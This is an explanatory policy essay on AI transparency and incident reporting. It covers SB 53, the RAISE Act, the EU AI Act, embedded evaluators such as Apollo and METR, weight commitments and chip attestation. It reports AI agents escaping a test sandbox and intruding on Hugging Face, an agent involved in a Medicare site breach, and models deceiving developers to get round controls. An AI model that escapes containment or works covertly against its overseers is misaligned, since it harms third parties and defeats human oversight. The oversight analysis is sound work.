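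*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for transparency. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM received 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney received 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people used their models after release.

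The fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in companies' behaviour. In 2025 the researchers added and tightened requirements, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The drops at Meta and Mistral can't be due to the added companies, but they may be partly due to the stricter requirements. To isolate the change in disclosure, the researchers would need to score the same companies' old and new documents against the same requirements.

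IBM, which sells models to large businesses, disclosed nearly everything on the list and stayed in business, so commercial necessity can't fully explain why its rivals disclose less. However, IBM isn't competing for the very top of the field and may have fewer secrets that a rival would want.

The index measures whether a developer has published information, but doesn't audit whether that information is true. It covers developers and their flagship models, so Australia couldn't have used it to learn about an unreleased model in a training run. Someone who receives abuse from an anonymous agent couldn't use it to find the agent's operator either, even if the developer had a perfect score.

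### When disclosure does harm, or nothing

Disclosure can also hurt people. In April 2024 *The Guardian* identified the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence agency, whose name the military keeps secret. He had published, under his initials, a book about combining human judgement with AI, and the electronic edition included an email address that led to an account in his name. Readers learned that the officer who ran the agency had long argued for machines that could produce targets quickly, which helps in judging Lavender, but anyone who wanted to attack him also learned his name. For most purposes of accountability, a forum needs to know which office made a decision, and it loses little by keeping the names of junior staff out of the public record.

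Publishing a building's location can help an attacker, as the Gulf strikes showed. Publicising a breach puts its victims in more immediate danger. If OpenAI had announced the flaw in the Medicare site on the day it found it, other people could have exploited it before Services Australia could fix it. Criminals could likewise use a public list of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified to identify ones that may have weak defences. But this risk doesn't justify delaying a private warning, and the 29 days before OpenAI's email left Services Australia more exposed.

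Disclosure may achieve little even when it does no harm. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires information and also someone who can judge the conduct and impose a consequence. Suppose a forum hears of one in five incidents and has the legal power to punish one in twenty of those. It can punish 1 per cent of all incidents. If a disclosure rule let it hear of every incident, it could still punish only 5 per cent. A government that improves only disclosure or only legal power will soon be limited by the other.

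People around the world read the Lavender report, but the Israeli military, which was best placed to act on it, disputed the account. The Medicare breach led to a public hearing within two weeks of Albanese's announcement, but no outlet has reported a penalty for OpenAI. In both cases publication let people ask better questions, and the response depended on who had power over the operator.

Secrecy can keep information from the public until after the decision it bears on. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop *The Oregonian* from obtaining figures on how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city gave up in December 2022 and released them. Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water the city supplied. The council had approved a new water agreement for Google's expansion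 13 months before the release.

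## Disclosing to some and not to others

Under graded disclosure, the public learns some facts about a model, regulators or auditors learn more, and the rest stay inside the organisation. This aims to keep most of the security that secrecy provides while giving someone outside enough information to judge the operator. Officials in The Dalles, for example, could have published how much water Google used without publishing a plan of its cooling system.

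One reasonable division, given what attackers and courts each need, would be:

| Fact | The public | Regulators or auditors | Nobody outside | Who disputes this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Any model in public use, so that customers can look up its flaws | Unreleased models involved in an incident, so that investigators can check where else they run | Experiments that affect no outsiders | David Lindner, who counts a model's anonymity as a defence |
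| Operator | Companies and public bodies, so that people can complain to them | Private individuals, under a court order, so that victims have a remedy | Users who have harmed nobody, for their privacy | People who can't trust their country's courts |
| Site | Owner, town, and water and power use, so that residents can object | Exact address and capacity, so that inspectors can visit | Plans of the power and cooling equipment, which would help a saboteur | Harris and Harris, who worry about what municipal records reveal |
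| Security measures | The standard claimed and whether an auditor confirmed it, so that customers can compare services | Test results and unfixed weaknesses, so that somebody can insist on repairs | Keys and alarm rules, which auditors can test without taking copies | Developers, who fear that auditors will carry secrets to rivals |
| Incident details | What happened, once the flaw is fixed, so that others can protect themselves | Full logs at once, so that they can check the operator's account | Victims' private data | Developers and evaluators, who disagree about redactions |

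When to disclose can be as contentious as whom to tell. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A short delay is reasonable, as it was for the flaw in the Medicare site, but without a deadline, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report indefinitely.

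### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, puts part of this into law for the largest models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting developers to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify the developers' claims. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

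When one of these developers releases a model, it must publish basic details such as the intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe outside evaluators' role, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, but they don't have to say where they keep them. A developer can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

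The state learns more than the public. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone's life is in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to the bill text published by Sidley. Officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

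These reports can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the developer to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and to say whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without naming the model or giving its location. The state would learn who the operator was only if the developer was running the model itself or chose to name the customer.

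### Would SB 53 have covered Hugging Face?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law didn't oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. It explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The statute has four categories, and the fourth makes the answer less certain:

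| Incident that SB 53 covers | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or takes weights, causing death or injury | No reported theft of weights or injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | The harm was far below the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
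| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth category excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but its agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, so the test was arguably not meant to elicit their escape. Even so, OpenAI would have to report the escape only if the agents had deceived the company, and breaking through a technical barrier isn't necessarily deception. The state would also have to show that the escape revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED is probably right that OpenAI had no clear duty to report, though its explanation omits this fourth category, which comes closest to requiring a report.

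OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after linking its agents to it, so a 15-day deadline would have made no difference. The deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Australia, although the law would have required OpenAI to report to California instead.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI also asked for a stronger law. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal, as quoted, doesn't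 mention reporting such incidents.

California learned more by using its ordinary legal powers. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests but had made only 27 public. The two figures may rest on different definitions of an incident, and no court has tested the claim. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

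### Whistleblowers

A reporting law depends on the developer to recognise an incident and admit it. SB 53 therefore protects some employees who report dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who notices unexplained copies of the weights might not qualify.

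The law protects an employee's report only if it goes to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, although other employment laws may give some protection.

That gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the employees sent. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals could discourage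 even legally protected disclosures.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows much of California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, where large developers must also register. The register won't identify the thousands of customers who operate the developers' models.

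Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor who can inspect a developer's systems might see which unreleased models it runs and where the weights are. California's incident form covers neither. How much of this the state or the public learns depends on what the auditor must include in the report.

The European Union's AI Act requires much more information about what a model is. A model's developer must keep technical documentation that includes the design, the number of weights, and the computing power and energy used in training. The developer gives this to the European Commission's AI Office on request, and a shorter description to companies that build on the model. If training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission publishes a list of the models it considers a systemic risk, and their developers must also report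 serious incidents without undue delay.

Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for information they strictly need. Much of the documentation stays with the developer until an official requests it, so there is less to steal from government offices.

The Act also creates a register of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, though these rules don't yet apply. Anyone will be able to look up a system's provider and purpose, and most public bodies that use one must register too. Systems used in policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have revealed anything about Lavender or the raid in Caracas.

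| Law | Identity | Operator | Location | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Public, at release | State, after an incident, if the developer was running the model | Not required | Public learns how the developer protects them |
| RAISE Act | Public, at release | State, after an incident, if the developer was running the model | Not required | Public learns how the developer protects them |
| EU AI Act | AI Office, on request; public, for models on the Commission's list | Public, for most public bodies with high-risk systems; officials only, for police and border agencies | Not required | Officials can ask how the developer protects them |

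These laws mostly cover developers. They would not require anyone to tell the target of an anonymous agent who operates the agent, or to tell a town which models run in its data centre.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further than the law required by letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That month both companies also signed a White House document in which they voluntarily pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators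 test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

The companies then had to decide what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports and would only redact confidential information.

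Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. In November, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research.

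On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares their terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
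| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

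ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "deep access" to resources such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. But Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

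OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks of access are "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious limit because the agent in the Medicare breach and the more capable agent in the Hugging Face intrusion were both unreleased. If a Transluce team found a similar danger in an internal model, the OpenAI board's safety committee would get the full report, but the public version would omit the result.

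The new terms are still better than those evaluators had a few years ago. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and that this work should not count as an audit. Transluce will now report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls a similar right to explain limits essential for the team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI.

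### Proof without publication

An evaluator can read a document, but may not know whether the model it describes is the one that customers are using. Cryptography can help by letting a developer commit to a set of weights without showing them to anyone. A *commitment* works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a random number r and joins it to the weights W.
2. It computes the hash c = H(r ‖ W), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", and publishes c with the date.
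3. Later, it gives r and W to an auditor, who computes the hash again and compares it with c.

If the two match, the developer had exactly these weights when it published c and hasn't changed them since. Nobody can work out the weights from c. Without the random number, anyone could test whether a bank's model was Llama 3.3 by hashing the public Llama files and comparing the result with the hash the bank published. Hashing is practical even for a 2-terabyte model, which takes about 17 minutes on a machine that reads 2 gigabytes a second.

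If Z.ai had published a commitment to its model's weights when the Ox Alpha test began, anyone could have checked that the weights released six days later were the same files. But Z.ai could still have served a different model during the test, so a commitment must be combined with a check on the running service.

Testing the outputs is too weak for this purpose. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that classifiers were only about 50 per cent accurate, the same as guessing, at distinguishing the replies of four models from those of their quantised copies. The paper discusses two stronger methods. In a zero-knowledge proof, the host proves mathematically that a reply came from the committed weights without revealing them, but this takes a lot of extra computation for large models. Remote attestation, the signed statement from a chip, takes much less computation but needs suitable hardware.

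A regulator could also use random checks. The host would record a commitment to every request, reply and setting as it happened. An auditor would later choose some of these records at random and recompute the replies from the committed weights. If the host had swapped the model on a share π of requests, the chance of catching at least one swap in n checks would be

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ.

If the host swapped 5 per cent of requests, 60 checks would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. This assumes that the auditor can distinguish a swap from ordinary rounding differences, and that the host records every request. The auditor would also need access to the weights, preferably on the developer's premises so that no further copy leaves the building.

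To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and times how long the chip takes to return the number signed with its secret key, as in remote attestation. The signature identifies the chip. Signing takes very little time, so the response time limits the chip's distance much more tightly than a model's reply time would. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it must be within about 600 kilometres. That rules out mainland China, whose nearest territory is roughly 2,000 kilometres away.

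The check proves that the key was near Singapore, but someone who extracted the key could answer from there while the chip ran elsewhere. A slow or missing reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be busy or the chip may be switched off. The check also doesn't show which model the chip is running or for whom.

The US Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips under export control within 180 days of becoming law. Its main purpose is to detect smuggling. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips and estimates the chips' location from delays in contacting Nvidia's servers. Such software can help honest owners keep track of their equipment, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. Chinese officials had already questioned Nvidia that summer about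 possible tracking and remote-shutdown features in its chips, and the company denied that the chips had any back doors. Mandatory checks would make such suspicions harder to dispel, and a server that held the location of every chip would be worth attacking.

### Leaks, dependence and trust

Any regulator that collects companies' secrets becomes a target. In 2016 hackers broke into the American securities regulator's filing system and stole unpublished company results, which traders used to make more than $4 million. Details of a model developer's unfixed weaknesses could be worth far more to a hostile state. If five offices held copies of an incident report and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵).

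This is a good reason to collect less and to inspect the most sensitive records where they are already kept. It does little to justify having no incident reporting, because a thief would learn little from a short statement under SB 53, and the developer's own systems hold the same facts in much more detail.

The assessors' dependence on developers is harder to fix. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of assessors' teams and choose which of its staff they meet. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of this criticism. Screening visitors is reasonable for security, but letting the company under review control the evidence is a much greater problem, even when the assessors accept no payment, as with Transluce.

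The prospect of a job with a developer can also make an auditor less independent. *Trust but Verify* notes that two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and that another now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Experts in a small field will often move between these organisations. Cooling-off periods can help, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them among its protocols. A stronger remedy would be for a public body to choose the auditors, pay them from a levy on developers, and give them a legal right to documents.

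Even a well-funded auditor may struggle to check everything. The team that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had six days at OpenAI and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Better access would not have solved that problem without more time and people.

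When the public isn't allowed to see evidence, it can still judge some of the conditions under which others saw it. Useful signs include who chose and paid the auditor, which requests the company refused, and whether redactions affected the conclusions. Incident counts are also useful if "incident" is defined broadly enough. From 2027, California must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined, but the present definition might exclude an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.
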